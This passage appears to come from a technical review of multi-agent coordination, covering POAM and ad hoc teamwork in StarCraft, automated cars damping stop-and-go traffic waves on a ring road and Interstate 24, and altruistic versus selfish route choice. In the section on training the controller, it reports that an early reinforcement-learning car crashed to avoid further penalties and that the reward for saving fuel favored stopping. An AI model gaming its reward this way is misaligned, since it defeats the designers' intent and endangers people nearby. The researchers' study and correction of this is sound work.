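Suppose the designer controls only one agent. If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the two outsiders chooses 1, which has a probability of 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 1, the team wins when both outsiders choose 0, which also has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Every policy is equally good, so training does not favor any of them.

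With two controlled agents, the choice matters. If each independently chooses 1 with probability *p*, the team wins with probability (1 − *p*)(1/3 + *p*). This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where the team wins with probability 4/9. An agent that has learned always to choose 1 does as well as any other when it is the only controlled agent, but a team with two copies of it never wins. Two agents that train together can learn to divide the roles, so that one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1. The team then wins whenever the outsider chooses 0, which happens with probability 2/3.

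Wang and colleagues confirmed this with learning agents. Agents trained as the only controlled agent won 45% of rounds when they played in that role, but two copies playing with one outsider won only 30%, with large differences between runs. Agents trained in varying numbers won 45% and 65% in these two situations, respectively.

The same game shows what can happen when an outsider replaces a member of a fully trained team. Three controlled agents can win every round if one particular member always chooses 1 and the other two always choose 0. If an outsider replaces the member who chooses 1 and the other two keep choosing 0, the team wins only a third of the time. It would win two thirds of the time if one of those two switched to 1, but a team that has trained only with itself has had no reason to learn this.

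Wang and colleagues found similar problems in five larger tasks. In predator-prey, three agents chase a fleeing target, and the team earns a point for each time step in which at least two of them touch it. The other four tasks are battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only what is nearby, while the game's built-in program controls a larger enemy force. The team earns rewards for damaging and killing enemies and for winning, up to about 20 points in total.

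The table compares a team that trained together using MAPPO, a standard algorithm, with a team of copies of a single ad hoc agent. In each pair, the first score is for the team without outsiders, and the second is an average over teams with every possible number of outsiders. The MAPPO team's outsiders came from teams trained by other standard algorithms, while the ad hoc agent's came from teams trained by any of five standard algorithms.

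| Task | Team trained together: alone / with outsiders | Copies of one ad hoc agent: alone / with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 10.6 / 3.4 | 15.7 / 9.1 |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 16.9 / 11.6 | 20.2 / 19.1 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 18.8 / 9.8 | 10.5 / 11.1 |
| 8 marines against 9 | 19.8 / 14.7 | 12.4 / 14.3 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 19.9 / 17.1 | 12.2 / 15.9 |

The jointly trained team scored lower in every task when outsiders joined. The copies had practised with outsiders, but in mixed teams they scored higher than the jointly trained team in only three of the five tasks. In the three marine battles, they also did worse with each other than with outsiders. Wang and colleagues think this is because a team with many copies differs so much from the teams in which the agent trained.

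These losses are probably larger than in a typical task. The researchers wanted outsiders with clearly different conventions, so they left out four other tasks in which separately trained teams worked together fairly well.

### How POAM works

Wang and colleagues developed *Policy Optimization with Agent Modelling* (POAM) to train controlled agents for mixed teams. Each controlled agent builds a summary of its teammates' behavior and uses it to choose its own actions.

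The summary comes from a neural network called the *encoder*. At each time step, the encoder takes in what the agent has just observed and done, and updates the *team embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the team so far.

Training also uses two other networks, the *decoders*, to make the embedding informative about teammates. From the embedding alone, one predicts what each teammate currently observes, and the other assigns a probability to each action the teammate might take. The penalty for an observation prediction is its squared error. For actions, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the action the teammate took, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The training program adjusts the encoder and both decoders to reduce the total penalty. This requires access to the teammates' observations and actions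 during training, but afterwards the encoder needs only the agent's own history.

The *policy network* takes the embedding and the agent's own observations, and outputs a probability for each action the agent could take. An agent can therefore respond differently to the same situation depending on how its teammates have behaved.

A *value network* uses the same information to estimate how much reward is still to come. If an action leads to more reward than estimated, training makes the policy more likely to choose it again.

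The value network learns from the experience of every team member, including the outsiders. The outsiders are already skilled when training starts, so they reach good situations that the controlled agents would take much longer to find. The policy network learns only from the controlled agents' experience, because its training method works poorly with actions that a different policy chose. The encoder and decoders learn from the controlled agents' histories but must predict all teammates. In predator-prey, they predicted outsiders more accurately than they predicted other controlled agents, whose behaviour kept changing during training.

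All controlled agents use the same networks, which keeps training efficient. Each agent receives its own identification number as an input, so two agents can still take different roles, as the game with 0 and 1 requires. The agents act separately and do not communicate, so the designer can add or remove agents without changing the networks.

### What the experiments found

The outsiders in training came from five teams, each already trained with a different standard algorithm and no longer learning. In each episode, the researchers picked one of these teams and replaced at least one member, and at most all but one, with controlled agents. They compared POAM with three alternatives: the best of the standard algorithms with no practice in mixed teams, copies of an agent that had trained with POAM as the only controlled member, and a version of POAM without the teammate model.

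POAM reached the highest final scores in predator-prey, the stalker battle and the smallest marine battle. In the two larger battles, the version without a teammate model learned more slowly but reached about the same level. Wang and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the embedding contains nothing that the agent hasn't already observed, and with enough training a policy network with a memory can learn to extract the same information. The largest battle also left less room for improvement, since even the team that had never trained with outside members lost only about 3 points there.

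The number of controlled agents mattered more. With only one, POAM did about as well as the agent that had always trained as the sole controlled member. With two or more, POAM did better than copies of that agent, whose scores fell as the controlled share rose. Since both methods model teammates the same way, the difference must come from POAM's practice in coordinating with other controlled agents.

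The researchers then tested outsiders trained with the same five algorithms but in separate runs, which gave them different conventions. Both POAM and the version without a teammate model did worse with them than with familiar outsiders. POAM still did clearly better than that version in the same three tasks, and better by a smaller margin in the two large battles. It also generally outperformed that version when the new outsiders had learned with algorithms that no training partner had used.

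The decoders' predictions became more accurate over the course of an episode, so the embedding seems to pick up information about the current team. When the value network could no longer learn from the outsiders' experience, performance fell substantially in both tasks tested, with or without the teammate model.

### Sharing credit and deciding together

POAM gives every controlled agent the whole team's reward, even if the agent contributed little. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley Machine*, try to reward each agent for its own contribution using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, members who contribute equally receive equal shares, members who contribute nothing receive nothing, and a member's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares of each. Each agent's reward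 is the team's reward minus the part that the value estimates attribute to the others. This method beat POAM in the three tasks with the smallest teams but only matched it in the battles with eight and ten marines.

Another limitation of POAM is that each agent chooses its actions separately. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), by much the same group that developed POAM, puts all the controlled agents under a single transformer, the type of network used in language models. The transformer chooses the agents' actions one after another, taking its earlier choices into account. In the game with 0 and 1, its choice for the second agent could depend on whether it had chosen 1 for the first.

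The stalker battle was the only test of this method. The method scored higher than an improved version of POAM with all five types of unseen outsiders, and needed less than half as much training. It had no decoders to predict what teammates would do, but its scores fell without the record of past observations and actions. Agents may therefore need a memory of their teammates more than an explicit model of them. However, the controlled agents have to share their observations throughout the task, which would be difficult for robots with an unreliable connection.

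*PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different weakness in agents that adapt to teammates. Ordinary reinforcement learning often settles on one dominant way of cooperating, even if several would work. To keep several available, the PADiff agent uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, with predictions about teammates guiding each step. The method is for a single controlled agent.

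### Several groups of outsiders

In POAM's experiments, the outsiders in any one episode all came from the same team, so they already knew how to work with each other. In *Multi-party Agent Relation Sampling for Multi-party Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zhang, Liang and Wu (2025) consider outsiders from several groups that are unfamiliar with one another. After a disaster, for example, rescue robots from different manufacturers may have to work together. The controlled agents then have to cope with each group's conventions and help the groups coordinate.

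Zhang and colleagues added a network that represents the team as a graph, with a point for each agent and links between agents that may affect each other. To save computation, their first version linked all agents within a group but only a few randomly chosen agents from different groups. With two groups of outsiders, this version did better than POAM and the other alternatives in four of five tasks and learned faster in the fifth.

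*PACT*, a later rewrite of the paper, uses a new method that links every agent to every other. It also makes the groups differ more by changing what each is rewarded for in training. In StarCraft, the most aggressive group loses points for staying far from the enemy, while the cautious groups gain points for distance and lose points when allies are hurt or killed. During training, the controlled agents' networks receive a label for each outsider's style and learn to produce similar summaries for outsiders of the same style.

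When the outsiders had styles that were absent from training, PACT scored on average 21% higher than the best alternative in each task. In the StarCraft battles, its teams killed more enemies and lost fewer of their own soldiers, so they did not win simply by taking more risks. But the style labels are available only because the researchers created the styles themselves. A designer who trains with other companies' robots would have to find a way to classify them.

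### Teams that change during a task

All of these teams keep the same members for a whole episode. In *open ad hoc teamwork*, teammates can also come and go during the task. In *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020) trained a single agent for this, using a graph network that can handle a varying number of teammates. One part of the system predicts what the current teammates will do, and another estimates the value of different combinations of actions. The agent uses both to choose its own best action.

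In *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022), teammates in the hunting game Wolfpack each stay for 25 to 35 time steps, then wait 15 to 25 before they can return. The maximum team size differs between training and testing, so the agent cannot rely on having practised with teams of the same size. In *Collaboration with Dynamic Open Ad Hoc Team via Team State Modelling*, Sun, Zhang and Cao (2025) report that their method scores higher and learns faster than earlier ones in Wolfpack and three other games.

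*Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) treats cooperation in a changing team as a problem of stability. Teammates with the same goal may still prefer some partners to others, and the controlled agent tries to make them more willing to work together.

### Outsiders who share the goal

The main limitation of this research is that the outsiders and the controlled agents have the same goal. Every member of a StarCraft team receives the same reward, so the experiments can measure how much adding outsiders hurts the team's performance, but not whether one group gains at the other's expense. POAM also has no defence against an outsider that exploits the team, because the problem definition excludes outsiders that work against the team.

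The outsiders are also nearly always other trained programs. In the POAM and PACT experiments, they had stopped learning, so they could not adjust to the controlled agents as people would. Even the unseen outsiders came from familiar kinds of training. In a 2024 research agenda also titled *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Caroline Wang acknowledges that POAM depends on a limited set of training teammates and proposes generating more of them automatically. Existing methods, like those used to create varied partners for Overcooked, mostly produce one partner for a two-player game.

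*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) argues that an agent among people should not assume everyone it meets is a potential collaborator, because people's goals only partly overlap. The agent has to decide whether to cooperate with someone before working out how. POAM's summary of past behaviour might help an agent recognise a teammate with a different goal, but training with a shared reward gives it no practice in deciding what to do next.

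## Automated cars smoothing traffic among human drivers

The outsiders in the StarCraft battles earned the same reward as the controlled agents, but highway drivers have their own destinations, and few would know that the car ahead is part of an experiment. Even so, researchers have used a small number of automated cars to smooth the traffic around them. The designer controls only these cars' speed, and the people behind them follow.

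### How small changes in speed become waves

In dense traffic, cars often slow down and speed up again with no visible cause, such as an accident or a merging lane. This pattern is called a *stop-and-go wave*. It travels backwards along the road as each driver reacts to the car ahead.

The wave grows because people react late. Suppose two cars are driving at 20 metres per second and the first slows to 18. If the second driver takes a second to respond, the gap shrinks by 2 metres. To get them back, that driver has to go slower than 18, for example at 17 for two seconds. The third driver then sees the car ahead slow by 3 metres per second instead of 2. After enough cars, somebody has to stop. Drivers also react late when traffic speeds up again, so they drive faster than average to close the gap and then brake hard at the next slow patch.

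A car that holds the average speed of traffic can absorb a stop-and-go wave. It lets the gap grow when the car ahead accelerates, then uses up the extra space when that car brakes. It covers the same distance in the same time as the car ahead, but the driver behind it can follow at an almost steady speed.

### The ring-road experiment

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) tested this on a circular, single-lane track 260 metres long. Only one of the 21 or 22 cars (less than 5%) was controlled. A trained driver always steered it, but a computer could set its speed. University employees drove the other cars. The researchers told them not to pass and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the traffic themselves. This instruction may have made the waves stronger than in ordinary driving.

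A wave appeared in each of three runs, after between 55 and 161 seconds. The researchers then tried a different way of driving the controlled car in each run:

- In run A, a program called FollowerStopper held a target speed that the researchers supplied, unless the car ahead was too close. At equal speeds, it began to slow down at a gap of 6 metres and commanded a stop at 4.5 metres. If the controlled car was closing in at 3 metres per second, these distances rose to 15 and 7.5 metres.
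- In run B, a trained person did much the same by watching the speedometer.
- In run C, a program aimed for the car's own average speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap, so it needed no outside information.

| Measure, without control / with control | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 / 0.64 | 2.36 / 1.19 | 3.85 / 1.74 |
| Fuel use (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 / 14.1 | 21.8 / 17.0 | 29.0 / 20.9 |
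| Hard braking (events per car per km) | 8.58 / 0.12 | 9.50 / 2.27 | 9.66 / 2.47 |
| Throughput (cars per hour) | 1,827 / 2,085 | 1,828 / 2,008 | 1,755 / 1,711 |

The figures with control come from the best period of each run, so they are closer to an upper limit than an average. In run A, the wave weakened at a target speed of 6.5 metres per second and almost vanished at 7.5. At 8, the target speed was faster than the traffic, so the controlled car kept having to slow down and a wave returned. Waves also returned in runs A and B when the controlled car went back to ordinary driving.

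In run B, a human driver halved the variation in speed, which suggests that the benefit comes from the style of driving and does not require automation. Run C, which is closest to what a car could do alone on a real road, made traffic much smoother, but 2.5% fewer cars passed per hour.

A ring is also an unusually favourable setting. The last car behind the controlled car is the one directly in front of it, so any smoothing behind the controlled car eventually smooths the traffic ahead of it too. On a highway, new waves keep arriving from ahead, and drivers can change lanes.

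### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities and carmakers called the CIRCLES consortium tested traffic smoothing with automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes the test as the largest experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway up to that time. It used 100 Nissan, Toyota and Cadillac cars with adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed but slows down to keep a chosen gap from the car ahead. The experimental software controlled only the speed of each car, while a recruited driver steered.

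Drivers looped along the highway from about 6:30 to 9:30 a.m. Two thirds of them drove 7.2 miles each way in the middle lanes, and the rest drove 6.6 miles each way in the rightmost lane (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*). The software was active only westbound, where the morning jams occur. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, put the expected share of controlled cars at 1 to 3%, with 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each one.

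The controlled cars did not communicate with each other. Each car sent its speed and position to a central server every second (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The server combined these reports with data from INRIX, a traffic information company. The INRIX data averaged speeds across all lanes over stretches of about half a mile and arrived about three minutes late, so the server first had to estimate current conditions. It then sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. A controlled car could slow down for a jam before its driver could see it.

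To record the results, 276 cameras on roadside poles covered 4.2 miles of the highway. Software turned each morning's video into about 600,000 vehicle paths. It often lost track of vehicles, for example at bridges, so the average path was only 311 metres long.

### Training the controller

Most of the fleet used a controller that Jang and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning. In the simulator, a lead car replayed a real drive recorded on Interstate 24. The controlled car followed it in a single lane, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. These drivers accelerated according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula:

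acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* is the driver's speed and *v*₀ is the speed they would choose on an empty road. The gap to the car ahead is *s*, and the gap they want is *s*\*, which grows with their speed and with how fast they are approaching that car. Drivers brake once the gap falls below about *s*\*. The researchers chose values that made waves grow, as they do in real traffic.

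The first version of the reward penalised only the controlled car's own fuel use and acceleration. In simulation, the car opened large gaps and sometimes crashed, which spared it further penalties. A second version added a penalty for very short or long gaps, but even when the controlled car saved fuel, the traffic as a whole did not. The third version also counted the fuel use of the 24 drivers behind, and Jang and colleagues made training account for more of the future. Miles per gallon then rose by 20% for the whole group and 27% for the controlled car. They made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The results suggest that a controlled car can help the drivers behind it without using more fuel itself.

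The version used on the highway had the following reward at each time step:

*r* = 1 − *c*₁*A*² − *c*₂(*v* − *v*ₚ)² − *c*₃*E* − *c*₄*P*

*A* is the controlled car's acceleration, *v* is its speed and *v*ₚ is the server's target speed. *E* is the average fuel use of the controlled car and its followers. *P* is 1 if the gap is too short or too long and 0 otherwise, and the *c* values set the weight of each penalty.

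On the road, the controller received the car's speed, recent accelerations and current cruise control settings, the server's target speed and recommended maximum gap, and whether any car was within about 80 metres, but not the distance to the car ahead. At lower speeds, it also received target speeds for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead. It then chose a maximum speed and one of three gap settings, which correspond to about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds of driving, and the car's cruise control handled the braking and acceleration. Relying on cruise control made control less precise, but allowed the researchers to use nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

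For safety, the software kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 miles per hour, and no more than 15 miles per hour below or 5 above the car's average speed over the previous second.

Smoothing can also slow traffic. The researchers trained one network for low speeds and another for high speeds, and switched between them at 60 miles per hour. When they tested the low-speed network in free-flowing simulated traffic, it saved fuel but cut the average speed from 72 to 52 miles per hour.

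The combined controller avoided this problem. In simulations with 4% of vehicles controlled, it reduced fuel use per mile by about 17 to 23% when a wave passed through moving traffic, but only 3% in a bottleneck and not at all in free-flowing traffic. In a simulation based on a congested drive on Interstate 24, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%. All of these savings are predictions from a single-lane model, with a larger share of controlled vehicles than the researchers expected on the highway.

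### Larger gaps and cut-ins

A controlled car needs spare room ahead to absorb a wave, but drivers in the next lane can use that room to cut in. At 30 metres per second, the longest gap setting leaves about 60 metres. If another car merges into the middle of that gap, the controlled car has less than 30 metres left and must slow down to restore its distance. The driver who cut in gains a place in the queue, but the drivers behind slow down too, so an attempt to absorb one wave may start another.

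Stern and colleagues warn that large gaps may trigger lane changes and make smoothing less effective. But they add that a car that changes lanes leaves a gap in its old lane, which can dampen waves there. The best gap is therefore probably large enough to absorb most braking but too small to attract many drivers.

Training does not produce this compromise if the reward is mainly for saving fuel. Jang and colleagues note that the surest way to save fuel is to stop. Their third version always kept the largest gap the rules allowed, so they added a penalty that grew with the gap. An early design also forced the car to accelerate when the gap exceeded 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever was longer.

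The researchers added lane changes to the simulator to test whether their controllers could cope with cut-ins. Their highway results cover speed, acceleration and fuel use, but not how often people cut in, so the downside of the larger gaps remains unclear. In the Toyota that Hayat and colleagues tested, a close cut-in could also switch off the controller. The driver then had to restore a suitable gap manually before turning the controller back on.

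### Results on the highway

The effect is hard to measure, mainly because nobody knows what traffic would have been like without the controlled cars. Traffic varies a great deal from day to day, and bad weather may have affected it on Tuesday, when the fleet stayed off the road except for a small test. Jang and colleagues therefore looked at whether vehicles close behind an active controlled car drove more smoothly than vehicles further back, rather than estimating savings by comparing days. They used data from Wednesday to Friday between 7 and 9 a.m.

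Speed variation and average fuel use were lower close behind a controlled car and rose steadily with distance. In slower traffic during part of Friday morning, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those between 300 and 600 metres behind.

Smoothing would produce this pattern, but it is not the only possible explanation. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly on average. The researchers attribute this to the controlled cars slowing down to open gaps, but slow traffic also packs cars closer together, so a vehicle in a slow stretch is more likely to have a controlled car nearby even if that car has no effect. The fuel figures have a similar weakness. They estimate fuel use at each instant from the vehicle's type and motion, and slower cars tend to burn less per second but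 take longer to cover each mile.

Technical problems add to the uncertainty. The server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not give a percentage for fuel saved on the highway. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by Berkeley researchers, gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. Even if correct, this figure does not apply to the whole highway, and any estimate from this test lacks a comparison without controlled cars.

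### One car and one wave

Hayat and colleagues examined a single Toyota more closely during the same week. Its controller used explicit formulas instead of reinforcement learning. At each moment, it calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest. The first would keep enough distance to stop even if the car ahead braked as hard as it could. The second would move the Toyota towards its target speed. The third was based on a prediction of the motion of the car ahead, so that the Toyota could respond as gently as possible.

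On Wednesday morning, the Toyota met a wave in the third of four lanes. The variance of speed was 19.6 among vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a fall of 52%. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and the measure used on the ring road, fell by about 31%, compared with 50 to 81% on the ring.

The result depends on how many of the vehicles behind are included:

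| Distance behind the Toyota | Speed variance compared with vehicles ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch. This makes it more likely that the Toyota caused the change, although the two lanes may have differed in other ways. The measurements cover only one wave, so they show that a single car can probably smooth traffic on a real highway, but not how often it would succeed.

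The distance gives a rough estimate of how many controlled cars a highway would need. If each car in slow traffic takes up about 25 metres of its lane, 600 metres holds 24 cars. Evenly spaced controlled cars could then keep a whole lane within range if they made up one in every 24 cars, or about 4%. That is more than the 1 to 3% expected on Interstate 24, but far below the 75% needed in the stag hunt when no outsider starts out cooperating. Drivers here don't have to decide to cooperate, they only have to follow a steadier car.

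## Altruistic cars choosing routes among selfish drivers

The controlled cars on Interstate 24 smoothed traffic by adjusting their speed, without changing their route. A designer could also have automated cars choose routes for the benefit of all traffic, for example by leaving a crowded road to other drivers. That usually makes the passengers' trips longer, and other drivers may change their own routes in response. Depending on the road network, replacing some selfish drivers with altruistic cars can shorten the average travel time, leave it unchanged, or lengthen it.

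### Two roads

Standard models of route choice treat traffic as a continuous flow, so one car has almost no effect by itself. Each road has a travel time t(f), where f is the amount of traffic on it. A selfish driver picks the route with the shortest travel time. An altruistic car picks the route with the lowest value of

t(f) + f t′(f)

where t′(f) is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. The second term is the delay that an extra car causes for everyone else on the road. If a road carries 100 cars and one more car slows each of them by two seconds, that car adds 200 seconds of delay.

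Suppose all traffic from one town to another takes one of two roads. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of traffic that uses it. Selfish drivers all take the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the wide one, so everyone travels for 1 hour. If they split evenly, half would travel for 1 hour and half for 0.5 hours, giving the lowest possible average of 0.75 hours.

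Selfish drivers therefore take 1/0.75, or 4/3, times as long as necessary. The *price of anarchy* is the highest value of this ratio in any network of a given type. It is 4/3 for networks in which travel times rise linearly with traffic, so this simple example is the worst case.

An altruistic car considers its own travel time plus the delay it adds for others. This total is x + x = 2x hours on the narrow road and 1 hour on the wide road. The car therefore takes the wide road whenever more than half of the traffic is on the narrow one. If a share *a* of the cars is altruistic, and *a* is at most 1/2, all the altruistic cars take the wide road. The selfish drivers take the narrow road and travel for 1 − *a* hours. The average travel time is *a* + (1 − *a*)² = 1 − *a* + *a*² hours.

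| Altruistic share | Altruists' average time | Selfish drivers' time | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.75 | – | 0.75 |

Unlike in the stag hunt, even a few altruists reduce the average travel time, but selfish drivers get all of the benefit until half of the cars are altruistic. When 20% of cars are altruistic, the altruists travel for 1 hour, the same as if everyone were selfish. If every driver were altruistic, they would average 0.75 hours, so mixing with selfish drivers adds an average of 0.25 hours to their trips. An altruist who switched to the narrow road would save 0.2 hours, and the temptation to switch grows with the share of altruists.

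Altruism also helps in a related model where a finite number of players each choose one of several resources open to all. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues prove in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) that if delays are linear and a share *a* of the players is altruistic, the total delay at equilibrium is at most (4 − 2*a*)/(3 − *a*) times the minimum. This bound falls from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruistic and 1 when all are.

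If each player needs a combination of resources, such as several roads in a row, altruism can make the worst case worse. The limit that Chen and colleagues report rises from 2.5 when all players are selfish to 3 when all are fully altruistic. A fully altruistic player moves only if doing so reduces the total delay, so a group can get stuck in a poor arrangement that several players would have to leave together. In the model where each car is a tiny part of the traffic, the result is optimal if all cars are altruistic, so altruism can be harmful only in a mixed population.

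### How altruism can backfire

*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows how this can happen with three parallel roads. In the version with linear delays, half the cars are altruistic. A detour always takes 2 hours, a main road takes 2x hours, where x is the amount of traffic on it, and a reserved road always takes 1 hour. Selfish drivers may use any of the three, but altruistic cars may not use the reserved road.

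If every car behaves selfishly, the cars that are barred from the reserved road take the main road and the others take the reserved road. The main road carries half the traffic, and everyone travels for 1 hour. If the barred cars become altruistic, they may instead take the detour while the selfish drivers take the main road. The altruists then travel for 2 hours and the selfish drivers still travel for 1, so the average rises to 1.5 hours.

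No altruist has a reason to leave the detour. The main road would take an altruist 1 hour, but the extra car would add 1 hour of delay for others, for the same total of 2 hours. The selfish drivers have no reason to move either, since the reserved road would also take them 1 hour.

The example relies on ties, but a small change removes them. If the detour takes 1.99 hours and the reserved road 1.01, selfish behaviour leads to an average of 1.01 hours. An altruist on the main road mistakenly assumes that the other drivers will keep to their routes, so it calculates that taking the detour would add 0.98 hours to its own trip and save the others 1.01 hours in total. But as altruists leave, selfish drivers move over from the reserved road and fill the space. Each selfish driver's trip ends up 0.01 hours shorter and each altruist's 0.98 hours longer, which raises the average to 1.495 hours.

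Brown measures this harm with the *perversity index*, the highest possible ratio between the total travel time in a mixed population and the total if all the same cars were selfish. His result covers series-parallel networks, which one can build from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. If travel times rise with at most the *p*th power of traffic and a share *a* of the cars is altruistic, the index is

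1 + *p* × min(*a*, 1 − *a*)

With linear delays, the index is 1.1 when 10% of the cars are altruistic and peaks at 1.5 with an even split. It exceeds the all-selfish price of anarchy of 4/3 when between one third and two thirds of the cars are altruistic. The index compares mixed traffic with all-selfish traffic, while the price of anarchy compares all-selfish traffic with the best possible arrangement. Selfish traffic is never faster than the best arrangement, so a mixed population that takes 1.5 times as long as a selfish one takes at least 1.5 times as long as necessary. When delays grow with the fourth power of traffic, a common assumption in traffic planning, the index peaks at 3, compared with an all-selfish price of anarchy of about 2.15.

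Brown's proof uses an earlier theorem that selfish drivers in a series-parallel network never do worse when some of the other cars become altruistic. Any increase in the total therefore falls entirely on the altruists, as the loss did on the controlled Stag players when there were too few of them.

The same results apply to road tolls, because a toll equal to f t′(f) gives selfish drivers the same incentives as altruistic cars. A city whose tolls influence only some drivers could therefore also make traffic slower.

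### Conditions for improvement, harm and no effect

Brown's index describes the worst-case network, which may not resemble the one a designer has. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) therefore look for conditions that a designer could check for a particular network. They assume that every car may use every road.

Altruism cannot raise the total travel time if no route carries more selfish drivers than the total number of drivers it carried when everyone was selfish. The altruists have then replaced some selfish drivers without pushing the rest onto other routes. Yi and Wei prove that this condition always holds when a trip consists of one or more stages, each with a choice of parallel roads. The two-road example is the simplest case. Brown's three roads also meet the condition, but the guarantee fails there because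 the altruists cannot use the reserved road.

Altruism makes no difference if all routes take equally long when empty and travel times rise with the same power of traffic on every road. An altruistic car then multiplies the congestion delay on every route by the same constant and adds the same empty-road time, so it ranks the routes exactly as a selfish driver does.

A small share of altruistic cars makes traffic worse if the extra time an altruist spends on its route, plus the resulting change in everyone else's travel time after the selfish drivers have adjusted, is positive in total. This condition applies when travel times are linear, altruistic cars are drawn to a single route that no selfish driver would use, and some technical requirements are met.

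Yi and Wei give an example based on the network in Braess's paradox, in which adding a road can slow everyone down. Two routes lead from the start to the destination, a link connects them halfway, and a slow direct road, with a travel time of f + 18.3, bypasses both. As the share of altruistic cars grows, total travel time rises until the share reaches about 5%.

With these road parameters, each trip takes about 13.89 units of time if everyone is selfish, and nobody uses the direct road. An altruist who takes it loses about 4.41 units and expects to save the other drivers at least 4.89. But the selfish drivers then change their routes, so the actual saving is only 4.38, less than the altruist loses. When 4% of the cars are altruistic, their trips take 18.34 units, while the selfish drivers' trips fall to 13.72.

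However, the total increases by only about 0.1%, and Yi and Wei had to choose the direct road's parameters carefully to produce this increase. With the road's original parameters, total travel time in the same network fell as the altruistic share grew, except in some ranges, where it stayed the same. The example therefore proves that harm is possible when all roads are open to everyone, but it gives no reason to expect much harm.

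### Why altruism is safe in some of these networks

Brown's result seems at first to conflict with a later paper he co-wrote, *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024). That paper proves that increasing the altruistic share never raises total travel time in a series-parallel network if altruistic cars and selfish drivers have access to the same routes and every possible route through the network is open.

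Hill and Brown show that the guarantee requires both conditions. When they bar altruists from one of three parallel roads, as in the earlier paper, total travel time rises from 2 to 3 with linear delays. In another network, they bar all drivers, altruistic or selfish, from continuing from one particular road onto another. The total then rises from 4 to 5 when half of the traffic is altruistic.

| Source | Network | Access to roads | Comparison | Total travel time |
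|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | Series-parallel | May differ between altruists and selfish drivers | Mixed population with all-selfish one, in the worst network | Up to 50% higher with linear delays |
| Yi and Wei | Two linked routes and a direct road | Same for everyone | Small altruistic shares with none, in one network | About 0.1% higher |
| Hill and Brown | Series-parallel with every route open | Same for everyone | Any altruistic share with a slightly smaller one | Never higher |

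The results are therefore compatible. Hill and Brown's guarantee does not cover Yi and Wei's network, which is not series-parallel because of the link between its two routes. Real street networks have many such links, and access may also differ, for example if a city approves automated cars for only some of its streets. The guarantee is more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting the effect in a whole city.

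### A planner that moves first

Coordinating the whole fleet through a central controller is not enough to avoid these problems. Yi and Wei prove that if travel times are *convex*, meaning that each additional car slows a road by at least as much as the one before, a controller that minimises total travel time reaches the same equilibria as cars that make altruistic choices separately.

When travel times are convex, a controller that routes all the altruistic cars cannot improve on the routes that separate altruists settle on, because both solve the same problem. For any given routes of the selfish drivers, the separate altruists stop changing routes when no small change would reduce total travel time. Convexity means that no large change would reduce it either. But the controller in this model also takes the selfish drivers' routes as given and does not consider how those drivers will react.

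In *Stackelberg routing*, by contrast, a central planner first routes a fraction of the traffic, and the remaining drivers then choose their routes selfishly (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2007, *The Impact of Stackelberg Routing in General Networks*). The planner can therefore choose routes that will still be good after the other drivers have responded.

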